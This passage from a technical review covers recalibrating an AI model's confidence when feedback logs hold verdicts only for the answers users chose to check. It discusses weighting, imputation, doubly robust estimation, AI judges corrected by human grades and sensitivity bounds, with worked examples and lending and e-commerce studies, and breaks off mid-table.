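*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from several past rounds at once converges for a broader class of problems than training on only the latest round. It also converged faster in the paper's tests. But like the original theorem, the analysis assumes that the operator sees the outcome of every case.

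### Retraining on accepted cases alone

Valdrighi and colleagues drop that assumption. Their lender, as described earlier, sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts.

They first show that retraining can fail even if the model has no effect on the population. Each loan applicant has a single feature *x*, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. All applicants would repay. The lender's model predicts repayment with probability σ(θ*x*), where θ lies between 0 and some maximum *B*, and the lender accepts anyone with θ*x* ≥ 0. If the lender saw every outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of 0.5, because a larger θ raises the prediction for the 10% but lowers it for the 90%.

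If the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only applicants with *x* = 1, all of whom repay. A larger θ always fits these data better, so the next model has θ = *B*. If *B* is 3, the model gives accepted applicants a 95% chance of repaying and everyone else 5%, although the true figure is 100% for both groups. Later rounds accept the same applicants and produce the same model. A lender that started at exactly θ = 0 would accept everyone and stay at θ = 0.

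The example is extreme by design. With an intercept, the model could have predicted repayment for everyone. Histogram binning would also have kept the two groups apart, but it would have had no labels for the rejected 90%. The example proves that the gap between the two ways of retraining can be as large as the set of possible models allows, but it doesn't show that the gap is usually that large.

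#### A worst-case loss for missing labels

The proposed remedy uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does have. For each one, it assumes that the probability of repayment lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The loss for a case without a label is then

ℓ₀ + log(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ)), with Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses the prediction would incur if the applicant repaid or defaulted. This expression is always higher than the expected loss for any probability between *l* and *u*. Cases with labels keep their ordinary loss.

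When the lender knows nothing, *l* = 0 and *u* = 1, and the formula with log loss becomes −log *p* − log(1 − *p*). This is the same as counting the case once as a success and once as a failure. In the running example, the 360 discarded answers would add 360 right answers and 360 wrong ones to the log, and the recalibrated confidence would be 840 / 1,360 = 0.62.

The estimate of 0.62 happens to be close to the true value of 0.60. The method would still give 0.62 if none of the discarded answers were right, which would make the true value 0.48, or if all of them were right, which would make it 0.84. Doing better requires narrower limits.

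Valdrighi and colleagues get narrower limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose 60% of an assistant's answers at raw confidence 0.6 are right, and accuracy can't change by more than 15 points when confidence changes by 0.1. Accuracy at 0.5 must then be between 45% and 75%, and accuracy at 0.4 between 30% and 90%. Answers that users checked at other confidence levels in earlier rounds can tighten these limits.

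The researchers prove that the resulting models stay near the stable model that full labels would lead to. If one refit with the worst-case loss differs from one with full labels by at most κ, the long-run distance is at most κ / (1 − η), where η = εβ / γ. That is 2κ if η is 0.5 and 10κ if η is 0.9. κ shrinks as the lender accepts more applicants or narrows the limits for the rest. The researchers don't prove that the models converge.

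The lender accepts applicants by their score alone, so its labels are missing at random given the features. In the running example, users also have their own impressions of the assistant's answers, so the labels are not missing at random. Limits based on the checked answers would therefore start from the wrong 75%, and only the widest limits, 0 and 1, would be sure to hold.

#### The lending simulation

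The researchers tested the method on simulated applicants based on real credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, the lender saw 100,000 applicants and accepted those with a predicted repayment probability of at least 0.5. Credit scores then rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others. These changes were larger for applicants whom the model had rated highly. The training objective also penalized the model for scoring Black and white applicants differently on average.

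They compared several ways of retraining with an ideal lender who saw every outcome:

| Retraining method | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst-case loss for missing labels | Loss close to the ideal lender's, and the smallest distance to its stable model |
| Accepted applicants only | Larger distance |
| Accepted applicants from the last three rounds | Almost the same as using only the latest round |
| Missing labels filled in with the model's own predictions, repeatedly | Larger distance, but loss matched the ideal lender's in runs with stronger reactions |
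| Doubly robust estimator | Diverged, with very high loss |

The third method is by Khorsandi and colleagues. Old data didn't help because earlier rounds were missing the same kind of applicant, just as pooling failed to correct the confidence in the running example. The doubly robust estimator combines filled-in labels with weights based on the chance of seeing each label, so it needs overlap, which a strict threshold rules out. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that this is why the estimator failed.

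With the worst-case loss, the average limits for rejected applicants narrowed to 0.16 and 0.24, and the final distance to the stable model was 0.212. The researchers had given the method the maximum rate at which repayment probability could change between similar applicants. A lender can't learn this rate from accepted applicants alone, because two populations could have the same repayment probabilities above the threshold and different ones below it. When the researchers estimated the rate from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287, almost twice the true value of 0.15. Using this estimate increased the distance to 0.363 but the loss by only 0.001. So even this method works best with some labels that don't depend on the model's decisions.

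### Guarantees that need every label

Other recent methods offer guarantees for models that change their own data, but need complete labels to do so.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, adjust a decision threshold instead of the confidence itself. For a coding agent, this could be the confidence above which it applies fixes without asking. The operator starts with a threshold so strict that the agent applies nothing, then lowers it in steps. Each new threshold must satisfy

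estimated loss + sampling margin + τ × (old threshold − new threshold) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable loss. The operator estimates the loss at the new threshold from labels collected under the old one. The last term allows for people's reactions to the change, and τ must be at least as large as their true sensitivity to it. With a probability the operator chooses, every threshold used keeps the loss at or below α, and the final one isn't much stricter than necessary.

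In a test on credit data, the loss counted delinquent borrowers who received automatic approval. Applicants reacted by changing their features to lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3. With 2,000 labelled cases per round and a loss limit of 0.3, the method kept the loss within the limit whenever τ was large enough, and also for some smaller values. Larger values of τ made the steps smaller, so the method took longer to reach the final threshold.

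The method needs labels for a random sample of all cases in each round, including those the model didn't approve. At the first threshold, the model approves nobody automatically, so a lender that saw outcomes only for automatic approvals would have no data for choosing the second threshold.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well a model generalizes from a sample to a wider population when both react to its predictions. Their bounds on the error grow with the share of the sample that changed. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted and the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model looks best on the sample, which is the part the operator can see.

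German employment records illustrate this, since job centres may offer training to people whom a model predicts will stay unemployed. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature after 14 days. Under the resulting bound, the log loss in the population exceeds the loss on the sample by at most 0.30, with 95% probability. The people whose features changed account for 0.29 of this. The bound is loose, since predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a log loss of only 0.69.

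Rodemann and colleagues also assume complete labels, but one of their results is useful for recalibration. The model fitted before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee, and data from later rounds are best used to measure how strongly people react. An operator could similarly keep the labels from before users saw any confidence. Those labels would still over-represent answers that looked good, but the displayed confidence could not have influenced which ones users checked.

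### When calibrated predictions cause harm

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that calibrated predictions are always achievable when outcomes react to them, even if the reactions are abrupt. The guarantee is called performative multicalibration. For every test *c* in a list that the operator chooses,

|average of *c*(*X*, *p*) × (*Y* − *p*)| ≤ ε

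where *p* is the prediction, *Y* is the outcome that follows it, and ε is now a small permitted error. A test might pick out answers about code with a displayed confidence above 0.7, for example. The average gap between confidence and outcome must then be small for those answers too.

The method makes predictions one at a time. For each case, it looks for a prediction at which its past errors cancel out, giving more weight to errors from similar cases and predictions. After *n* rounds, the final predictor picks one of the *n* earlier prediction rules at random for each new case. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

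Unlike the convergence theorem, Perdomo's result needs no limit on sensitivity, but it assumes that an outcome follows every prediction. A discarded answer has no recorded outcome, so its error can't be included in the sum. Applied to a feedback log, the method would calibrate confidence only for the answers that users checked.

The same work shows that calibration can be a poor goal when predictions influence outcomes. In Perdomo's example, an event has probability *p* + 0.01 if the prediction *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. No single prediction is calibrated. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is close enough to calibrated to pass every test that varies smoothly with the prediction. But this forecaster's Brier score is about 0.25, the worst any predictor can get here. Always predicting 1 would make the event happen 99% of the time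 and give a Brier score of 0.01.

A self-fulfilling prediction can do more direct harm. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 10% of a group of customers would default at the standard rate and 30% at the higher one. If the model predicts 30%, the bank charges the higher rate and 30% default. If the model predicts 10%, the bank charges the standard rate and 10% default. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated and stable, but the first leads to 20 more defaults per 100 customers. Refitting the model would never reveal this, even with a label for every customer, because the bank only sees what happens at the rate it charges. It would have to offer both rates to similar customers and compare how many default.

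## Can the missing labels be reweighted or filled in?

An operator can correct some of these errors using the log. In the two-topic example, 82% of checked answers were right, compared with 70% of all answers, because users checked 80% of the answers on the stronger topic and only 20% on the weaker one. The log records the topic of every answer, checked or not, so the operator can give more weight to the checked answers on the weaker topic or predict the missing verdicts.

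### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting gives each checked answer a weight of one divided by the probability that it was checked. A checked answer on topic A then counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 answers, and one on topic B as 1 / 0.2 = 5.

| | Checked | Checked and right | Weight | Weighted total | Weighted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 400 | 360 | 1.25 | 500 | 450 |
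| Topic B | 100 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| Both | 500 | 410 | | 1,000 | 700 |

The weighted share of correct answers is 70%, as it should be. All four recalibrators can use such weights. Histogram binning and isotonic regression take weighted shares, while Platt scaling and temperature scaling minimise a weighted log loss. Weighting also helps in the earlier example with five confidence levels. Users checked only 5% of the answers at the bottom two levels, and Platt scaling gave those levels 0.56 and 0.45. If each label from those two levels counts 20 times, Platt scaling gives 0.33 and 0.17, the same as if users had checked every answer.

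Operators rarely know the checking probabilities, but they can estimate them by training a second model to predict from the logged features whether an answer gets checked. The log records whether each answer was checked, so the second model has no missing labels.

The method requires labels to be missing at random. In the running example they are not, because users recognise some wrong answers and nothing in the log reflects this. The second model would give every answer a checking probability of 0.64 and a weight of 1.5625. The 480 right answers would then count as 750 and the 160 wrong ones as 250. The weighted sample would have the correct size of 1,000, but 75% of its answers would be right, the same as before weighting.

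The other condition is overlap, which real decision-makers can violate on a large scale. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. About 46% came from people with credit scores below 660, none of whom received a loan, so reweighting the accepted applicants can't show how that group would have repaid.

Another problem with the LendingClub files is that they list the requested amount for rejected applications, but the company's credit department may have reduced the amount listed for issued loans. A model that predicts acceptance could rely on such differences in record-keeping. An assistant's log could cause the same problem if it stored more detail about answers that users acted on.

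### The cost of large weights

Suppose a log holds 1,000 checked answers, of which 990 had a checking probability of 0.9 and 10 had one of 0.02. The inverse-probability weights are 1.11 and 50, so the ten rare answers represent 500 of the 1,600 answers in the weighted total. Changing the verdict on one of those ten moves the weighted accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of equally weighted labels:

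effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,600² / 26,222, or about 98. If 60% of answers are right, the standard error is roughly 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 equally weighted labels. The formula is only a guide, because the true error also depends on how much accuracy varies within each group.

Operators can cap the weights, but this adds some bias. Suppose 80% of the common answers and 30% of the rare ones are right, and the true overall share is 64%. Without weights, the estimate from the log is about 80%. Capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size from 98 to 648, but the estimate is 76%, so most of the error remains.

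### Filling in labels

Imputation means predicting the missing labels. The operator fits a model of correctness to the checked answers, using all the logged features, and applies it to the unchecked ones. In the two-topic example, users left 100 answers on topic A and 400 on topic B unchecked. At the checked answers' accuracy rates of 90% and 50%, these would include 90 + 200 = 290 right answers. Adding the 410 right answers in the log gives 700. The Begg and Greenes correction for medical tests uses the same step.

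Imputation avoids large weights, but it depends on how accurately the prediction model handles answers unlike those it learned from. A model that used raw confidence and ignored the topic would predict 82% for every unchecked answer and leave the estimate at 82%. In the running example, imputation would mark 270 of the 360 discarded answers as right, so the estimate would stay at 75%. The estimate would also appear to rest on 1,000 labels instead of 640, which could make the operator more confident in a wrong figure.

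### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with predictions for all answers, then uses weighted verdicts to correct them:

estimated share right = average over all answers of [*m*(*X*) + *O* × (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) / π(*X*)]

Here *m*(*X*) is the predicted chance that the answer is right, and π(*X*) is the estimated chance that it gets checked. An unchecked answer has *O* = 0 and contributes only its prediction. A checked answer also contributes the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar answers that nobody checked.

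Suppose *m* is wrong and predicts 0.82 for both topics, but the checking probabilities are correct. On topic A, 360 of the 400 checked answers are right, 32 more than predicted. Dividing 32 by the checking probability of 0.8 gives a correction of 40. On topic B, 50 of the 100 checked answers are right, 32 fewer than predicted, and dividing −32 by 0.2 gives a correction of −160. The two corrections add up to −120 out of 1,000 answers, which lowers the estimate from 0.82 to 0.70.

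If *m* correctly predicts 0.9 and 0.5 but the operator wrongly assumes a checking probability of 0.5 for both topics, the estimate is again 0.70. The prediction errors on each topic add up to zero, and dividing them by the wrong probability still gives zero. If both models are wrong in these ways, the corrections of +64 and −64 cancel and the estimate stays at 0.82.

One correct model is enough because the two models' errors multiply. Guo, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation*, give the bias as the size of the average, over all cases, of

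(1 − true checking probability / estimated checking probability) × (true value − predicted value)

If the ratio of probabilities is 0.9 and the predictions are 5 points off, the bias is only half a point. But small checking probabilities still make the estimate noisy, and poor predictions can make it noisier than weighting alone would.

To fit Platt scaling this way, the operator replaces *Y* in the formula with each answer's log loss and *m* with the predicted log loss. For histogram binning, the operator averages the bracketed quantity within each bin. A bin with few answers may get a confidence below 0 or above 1, because a right answer on topic B contributes 0.5 + 0.5 / 0.2 = 3 and a wrong one contributes −2.

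The doubly robust estimator still requires both conditions. It diverged in the lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, where a strict threshold ruled out overlap. In the running example, both of its models would be wrong because their inputs don't include what the users saw.

### A log from one population and users from another

An operator may also want to use one group's feedback to predict performance for another, such as a new customer's employees. Suppose the new group asks 20% of its questions about topic A and 80% about topic B. If accuracy within each topic stays the same, 58% of the answers will be right. Correcting the log only for selective checking gives an estimate of 70%. Correcting only for the new mix of questions also gives 70%, because half of the reweighted labels still come from topic A.

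Ulichney and Coston handle both problems together. They have features and some labels from a source population, and only features from a target population. Their aim is to estimate the average loss a fixed model would have in the target population:

estimated loss = average over target of μ(*X*) + average over source of [*w*(*X*) × *O* / π(*X*) × (*L* − μ(*X*))]

*L* is the actual loss on a labelled case, and μ(*X*) is the predicted loss. The weight *w*(*X*) is how common a case is in the target population relative to the source. In the example, the weight is 0.4 for topic A and 1.6 for topic B.

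The method makes four assumptions:

- Labels in the source population are missing at random.
- Cases with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations.
- Every kind of source case has some chance of getting a label.
- No kind of case is vastly more common in the target population than in the source.

Ulichney and Coston fit the models for μ, π and *w* on one part of the data and apply the formula to another. They prove that the bias from these models becomes negligible compared with sampling error if each model's error shrinks faster than *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the sample size. This rate allows the use of flexible machine-learning models, whose error often shrinks more slowly than that of simpler models.

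The main tests use eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. The researchers trained a prediction model at one hospital with typical patients and estimated its error at three others. The first had younger patients and more African American patients, the second had more white patients, and the third had older patients and more patients whose ethnicity was unknown or "other".

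In the first experiment, the researchers used real patients' features but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a label. The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for differences between the source and target patients overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as labelling depended more strongly on age. A method that corrected only for selective labels was nearly unbiased when the source and target patients were alike, but biased when they differed.

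The advantage was smaller for total error, which includes random variation as well as bias. At each of two hospitals, one of the simpler methods did about as well as the combined one, and at the third the results were too uncertain to choose between the methods.

A second experiment used real laboratory results as labels, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. A patient had a label only if a doctor had ordered the test. For B-type natriuretic peptide, a marker of heart strain, the combined method estimated a clearly larger prediction error at two hospitals than the method that corrected only for selective labels. Nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been, so the experiment can't show which estimate was more accurate.

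The researchers also simulated a hidden factor that affected both the outcome and the chance of a label. All the methods became more biased as its influence grew. The combined method was among the best when the influence was mild or moderate, but every method failed when it was strong.

Ulichney and Coston evaluate models but don't recalibrate them. An operator could use their formula, with the Brier score as the loss, to compare two recalibrators on all answers if the four assumptions held. This would avoid the misleading held-out test described earlier.

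### Purchases that follow clicks

Online shops have dealt with a similar problem. They want to know how likely a user is to buy an item after clicking on it, but they see this outcome only for items the user clicks. *Large-Scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2019) used three weeks of data from the Chinese shopping app Taobao, in which users saw items 11.5 billion times, clicked about 600 million times and made 8.3 million purchases.

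A model trained only on clicked items predicted purchases with an AUROC of 0.817. Inverse probability weighting raised this to 0.821, and a doubly robust model reached 0.827. The doubly robust model also used what it learned about clicks to predict purchases, so the correction may not explain the whole gain. Treating every unclicked item as one the user would not have bought gave 0.816, slightly worse than ignoring those items.

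AUROC gains of a few thousandths can matter to a shop with billions of impressions, but they are little evidence of better calibration, because AUROC measures only ranking. Zhang and colleagues also had no unbiased test data, since a shop can't make users click on random items. They instead measured how well each model predicted a click followed by a purchase, an outcome they knew for every item shown. The AUROC for that prediction rose from 0.763 to 0.772.

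Guo, Zou and colleagues found two public datasets with fairer tests, one of coats and one from Yahoo. People had rated items they chose themselves and also items the researchers had picked at random. The models learned from the first kind of rating and had to rank the second. The scores below are higher when well-liked items appear near the top of a list of four:

| Method | Coats | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
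| No correction | 0.943 | 0.747 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.955 | 0.752 |
| Existing doubly robust method | 0.927 | 0.727 |
| Doubly robust method by Guo, Zou and colleagues | 0.991 | 0.755 |

Plain weighting helped only a little, and on lists of six coats it did slightly worse than no correction. The existing doubly robust method also did worse than no correction, despite its theoretical guarantee. The new version chooses its prediction model to reduce the variance of the final estimate, giving extra weight to errors on cases unlikely to have a label.

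A simulation in the same work shows how much weighting depends on the checking probabilities. When each weight was an equal mixture of the correct weight and a constant, weighting removed about half of the error in the estimated loss in all five settings. Crude imputation was worse than no correction in four of the five.

Ahn and Lee (2025), in *On Predicting Post-Click Conversion Rate via Counterfactual Inference*, fill in a purchase label for each unclicked item. They acknowledge that the data cannot determine what users would have done had they clicked, so they simulate one plausible outcome. In a five-day test on a live advertising platform, their model led to a 17% higher conversion rate and a 23% lower cost per conversion than a model with inverse probability weighting.

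The test compared two corrections with each other but not with an uncorrected model, so it doesn't show how much either one helped. Results also vary between studies. On one public Taobao dataset, Zhang and colleagues reported a higher AUROC for their doubly robust model than for an established model without such a correction (0.693 against 0.686). When Ahn and Lee ran both models on that dataset, the doubly robust model scored slightly lower (0.644 against 0.647).

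One of Ahn and Lee's two ways of filling in labels would be a poor choice for recalibration. It marks the most promising unclicked items as purchases until unclicked items have the same purchase rate as clicked ones. This can improve ranking, but in the running example it would mark 75% of the discarded answers as right, which would reproduce the error in the log.

### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders call this problem reject inference because they must infer whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Most studies test their methods on accepted applicants, which hides the error. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had a better test, using loans that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random. Those loans show how a model performs on the full range of applicants.

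The researchers trained models on Monedo's ordinary loans with different corrections and tested them on the random ones:

| Training method | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 0.182 |
| Count all rejected applicants as defaults | 0.668 | 0.235 |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 0.184 |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 0.180 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 0.176 |

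Reweighting improved the ranking of applicants but made the Brier score slightly worse, which Kozodoi and colleagues attribute to poor calibration. Parceling groups rejected applicants by score and assigns each group a default rate, which the lender can set higher than the rate among accepted applicants with similar scores. This works when the lender correctly guesses how much the two rates differ. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, bias-aware self-learning, fills in labels for only some of the rejected applicants, and most of its benefit came from filtering which ones to use.

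These gains are modest even though Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which makes it more plausible that its labels were missing at random. An assistant's users apply their own judgement in deciding which answers to act on, so the same methods would probably help less there.

The standard corrections were less successful at estimating a model's performance. When the researchers estimated the Brier score from accepted applicants alone, the typical error was 0.031. Reweighting increased it to 0.035 and a doubly robust estimator to 0.051. They blame the large number of features, which made losses hard to predict, and the changes needed to adapt the estimator to lending.

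Their own evaluation method reduced the error to 0.007. It starts from a prior estimate of each rejected applicant's risk, such as the score from the lender's current model. It then repeatedly draws possible outcomes from those risks and averages the resulting performance. In simulations, it worked better than ignoring rejected applicants even when the prior was quite inaccurate. An operator would need a comparable prior for discarded answers, and a prior learned from the feedback log would start with the log's bias.

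*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines an earlier correction for a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted after being accepted. It concludes that the data do not identify the quantity the correction was meant to adjust for. The method could produce an answer because its assumptions supplied information missing from the bank's records.

### Automatic judges

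An operator can also have another AI model grade the discarded answers. This is cheap and covers every answer, but the grading model makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 90% of the 600 right answers in the running example and 30% of the 400 wrong ones. It then passes 540 + 120 = 660 of the 1,000, which would put the confidence at 0.66 instead of the correct 0.60.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023, corrects the judge with a smaller set of human grades:

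estimated share right = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the human-graded answers

If humans grade a random 100 answers, they will find about 60 right, while the judge passes about 66 of the same 100. The correction is −0.06, which lowers the estimate to 0.60. This is the doubly robust formula with the judge as the prediction model. Because the operator chose the human-graded answers at random, it knows exactly how likely each answer was to be checked, and the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor.

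A better judge reduces the number of human grades needed. With this judge, 100 human grades give a standard error of about 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 without it. If the judge passed 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, which would take 340 human grades without a judge.

The human-graded answers must be a random sample of all answers, or at least have known chances of selection. If an operator instead used the 640 answers that users checked, the judge would seem to need no correction and the estimate would stay at 0.66. The judge would pass 432 of the 480 right answers and 48 of the 160 wrong ones, for a total of 480, the same number that users found right. Ulichney and Coston point out that prediction-powered inference does not itself address labels missing because of past decisions.

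Even without random human grades, the judge's verdict can serve as an extra logged feature. In the log, 90% of the answers the judge passes are right, as are 30% of those it fails. Applying these rates to all 1,000 answers gives an estimated accuracy of 0.70. This removes about a third of the 15-point error, because the verdict captures part of what users noticed about the answers.

### Recalibrating without verdicts

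Two proposals from 2026 fit the recalibrator without correctness labels, so users' choices about what to check cannot bias it directly, but each requires a different assumption.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator has a second model that is weaker but calibrated. In the paper's example, a strong model predicts 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker model always predicts 50%. If the weaker model is calibrated, half the cases must be positive, so the strong model's average is too low.

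The method picks the correction closest to the strong model's predictions among those that could be true if the weaker model is calibrated. In this example, it raises those predictions to 20% and 80%. As long as the true rates in the two halves average 50%, this lowers the Brier score by 0.01, whatever the individual rates are. If both models could be calibrated at once, the method changes nothing.

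The researchers tested this on language models with 8 billion parameters. The strong model was the version trained to follow instructions, and the reference was the base version from before that training, which is often less accurate but better calibrated. They compared the resulting ECE with that of temperature scaling fitted to correct labels:

| Model and test | No correction | Temperature scaling with labels | Reference model, no labels |
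|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, general knowledge | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3, common sense | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1, general knowledge | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1, common sense | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.105 |
| Ministral 3, general knowledge | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Ministral 3, common sense | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.057 |

The method reduced the error every time and beat temperature scaling in three of the six cases. All the questions were multiple choice, and the calculation may become impractical for open-ended answers. Kong, Wang and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to check that the reference is well calibrated. If that set came from a feedback log, the check could favour a reference that is miscalibrated over the full set of answers. In the running example, a reference that always gave 0.75 would look perfectly calibrated on the log, and the method would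 then raise the correct 0.6 to 0.75.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) replaces correctness labels with agreement between two of the model's own answers. The operator has the model answer each question twice and records whether the answers match. Isotonic regression then estimates how often answers at each raw confidence match a second attempt, and that estimate becomes the corrected confidence. After deployment, the model needs to answer each question only once.

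Across 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, the method cut the average ECE of token-based confidence from 0.197 to 0.069. A version trained on correct labels reached 0.051. The gap between the two versions was smaller in mathematics (0.045 against 0.038) than in question answering (0.094 against 0.064).

The method assumes that a model's repeated answers to a question agree about as often as they are right. There is a proof that the corrected confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows, but it doesn't cover correctness. If a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty and gives it every time, agreement is perfect and the corrected confidence is close to 1.

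The relationship between confidence and agreement can also change from one task to another. A correction fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another had an average ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 without any correction. A version that learned a new confidence score from the model's internal state did better, at 0.095.

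## What can be concluded when users know things the log does not record?

In the running example, users recognise some wrong answers from knowledge the log does not contain. Reweighting and imputation therefore both estimate accuracy at 75%, the same as in the log, although only 60% of all answers are right. An operator can still work out the range of accuracies consistent with the log and narrow it with outside evidence or an experiment.

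### Two worlds with the same log

The operator sees 480 right answers, 160 wrong ones and 360 without a verdict. At least two situations fit these counts:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, checked and discarded | 480 and 120 | 480 and 270 |
| Wrong answers, checked and discarded | 160 and 240 | 160 and 90 |
| Share of right answers that users check | 80% | 64% |
| Share of wrong answers that users check | 40% | 64% |
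| Checking ratio | 2 | 1 |
| Share of all answers that are right | 60% | 75% |

World A is the running example. In World B, users can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and the recalibrator's figure of 0.75 is correct. Both worlds produce the same proportions in the log, so a longer log would not help the operator tell which world they are in.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove a general version of this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They start with any model in which the missing values themselves affect what goes missing, and replace its predictions for those values with the ones that missing at random would imply. They leave everything the model implies about the observed data unchanged, so the new model fits that data exactly as well. World B is World A's counterpart in this sense, and the two differ only in what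 they imply about the 360 discarded answers.

Some checks only appear to test the assumption that labels are missing at random. An operator who makes this assumption will fill in 270 of the discarded answers as right, and can then confirm that users checked 64% of right answers and 64% of wrong ones. These rates match because the operator used the assumption to fill in the missing labels. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) warns that completed data can satisfy an assumption by construction, whatever process generated the data.

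### Bounds that need no assumption

The discarded answers can't be worse than all wrong or better than all right:

lowest possible accuracy = 480 / 1,000 = 0.48

highest possible accuracy = (480 + 360) / 1,000 = 0.84

The width of this interval equals the share of answers without a label, here 36 points. More data reduces the sampling error at each end, which is between one and two points with 1,000 answers, but leaves the width unchanged. In the code-editor logs described earlier, programmers accepted 26% of completions. Even if the operator knew whether each accepted completion was correct, the interval would be 74 points wide.

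The counts also limit the checking ratio to between 0.57 and 3.25, and the log alone can't narrow that range. If all 360 discarded answers were wrong, users would have checked every right answer and 160 of 520 wrong ones, a ratio of 3.25. If all 360 were right, users would have checked 480 of 840 right answers and every wrong one, a ratio of 0.57.

### Assuming a limit on the checking ratio

A sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on how strong the selection is, then works out what follows. By the log-odds formula from earlier, the true odds are the odds in the log divided by the checking ratio. The log's 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3:

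| Assumed checking ratio | True share right |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.75 |
| Between 1/1.25 and 1.25 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| Between 1/1.5 and 1.5 | 0.67 to 0.82 |
| Between ½ and 2 | 0.60 to 0.86 |

The top of the last range is slightly too high, because the counts already rule out anything above 0.84.

The same analysis can be used to calculate how much selection would overturn a decision. Suppose a coding agent applies any fix with a confidence of at least 0.7. The log's figure of 0.75 is high enough, but the true share falls below 0.7 if the checking ratio exceeds 1.29. An operator who can't rule out a ratio of 1.3 shouldn't let the agent apply these fixes based on the log alone.

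Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) use this approach for lending in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. They limit how much the outcomes of selected and unselected cases can differ, because they think it is harder to judge how hidden factors affected past human decisions. In their notation,

true share = share among selected cases + fraction unselected × δ

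where δ is the rate among unselected cases minus the rate among selected ones. In the running example δ is 0.33 − 0.75, or about −0.42, which gives 0.75 − 0.36 × 0.42 = 0.60.

The researchers applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at an Australian bank, which funded about a third of them. A credit score's mean squared error was 0.169 for funded applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for other funded applicants. Across all applicants, this gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded features. Judging whether that is plausible requires knowledge of the bank's customers.

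### Defending a range

If the log holds only answers that users chose to act on, and users prefer answers that look right, the ratio is probably at least 1. Assuming only this lowers the top of the assumption-free interval from 0.84 to 0.75. The argument fails if users are more likely to report failures than successes.

The size of the ratio is harder to justify. An operator could take it from a similar product where someone has judged the discarded answers. The error rates from the code-review study described earlier put the running example's accuracy between 0.65 and 0.74, corresponding to ratios of about 1.6 and 1.1. The true accuracy is 0.60, which falls outside this reasonable-looking range because users in the running example are better at spotting errors than those in the study.

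Rambachan and colleagues also consider proxy outcomes, which are available for every case and related to the missing outcome. They assume that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often in selected and unselected cases. The automatic judge from the previous section could be such a proxy. It agrees with 85% of the verdicts on checked answers and passes half of the discarded answers. If it is also correct on 85% of the discarded answers, between 35% and 65% of them are right, and the overall accuracy is between 0.61 and 0.71.

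The true value also falls just outside this range. The judge is better at recognising right answers than wrong ones, and most discarded answers are wrong, so its agreement on them is actually 77%. Using 77% would give a range of 0.58 to 0.74, but the operator couldn't know that figure without grading discarded answers.

### Users who act more readily than others

Differences between users also provide information. If two users have similar questions, the one who acts on answers more readily will check some that the more cautious user would have discarded.

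Suppose the 1,000 answers go at random to two groups of users, so that 300 of the 500 answers in each group are right. Together the groups produce the same log as before:

| | Right answers checked | Wrong answers checked | Share of all 500 checked | Share right among checked | Bounds on accuracy |
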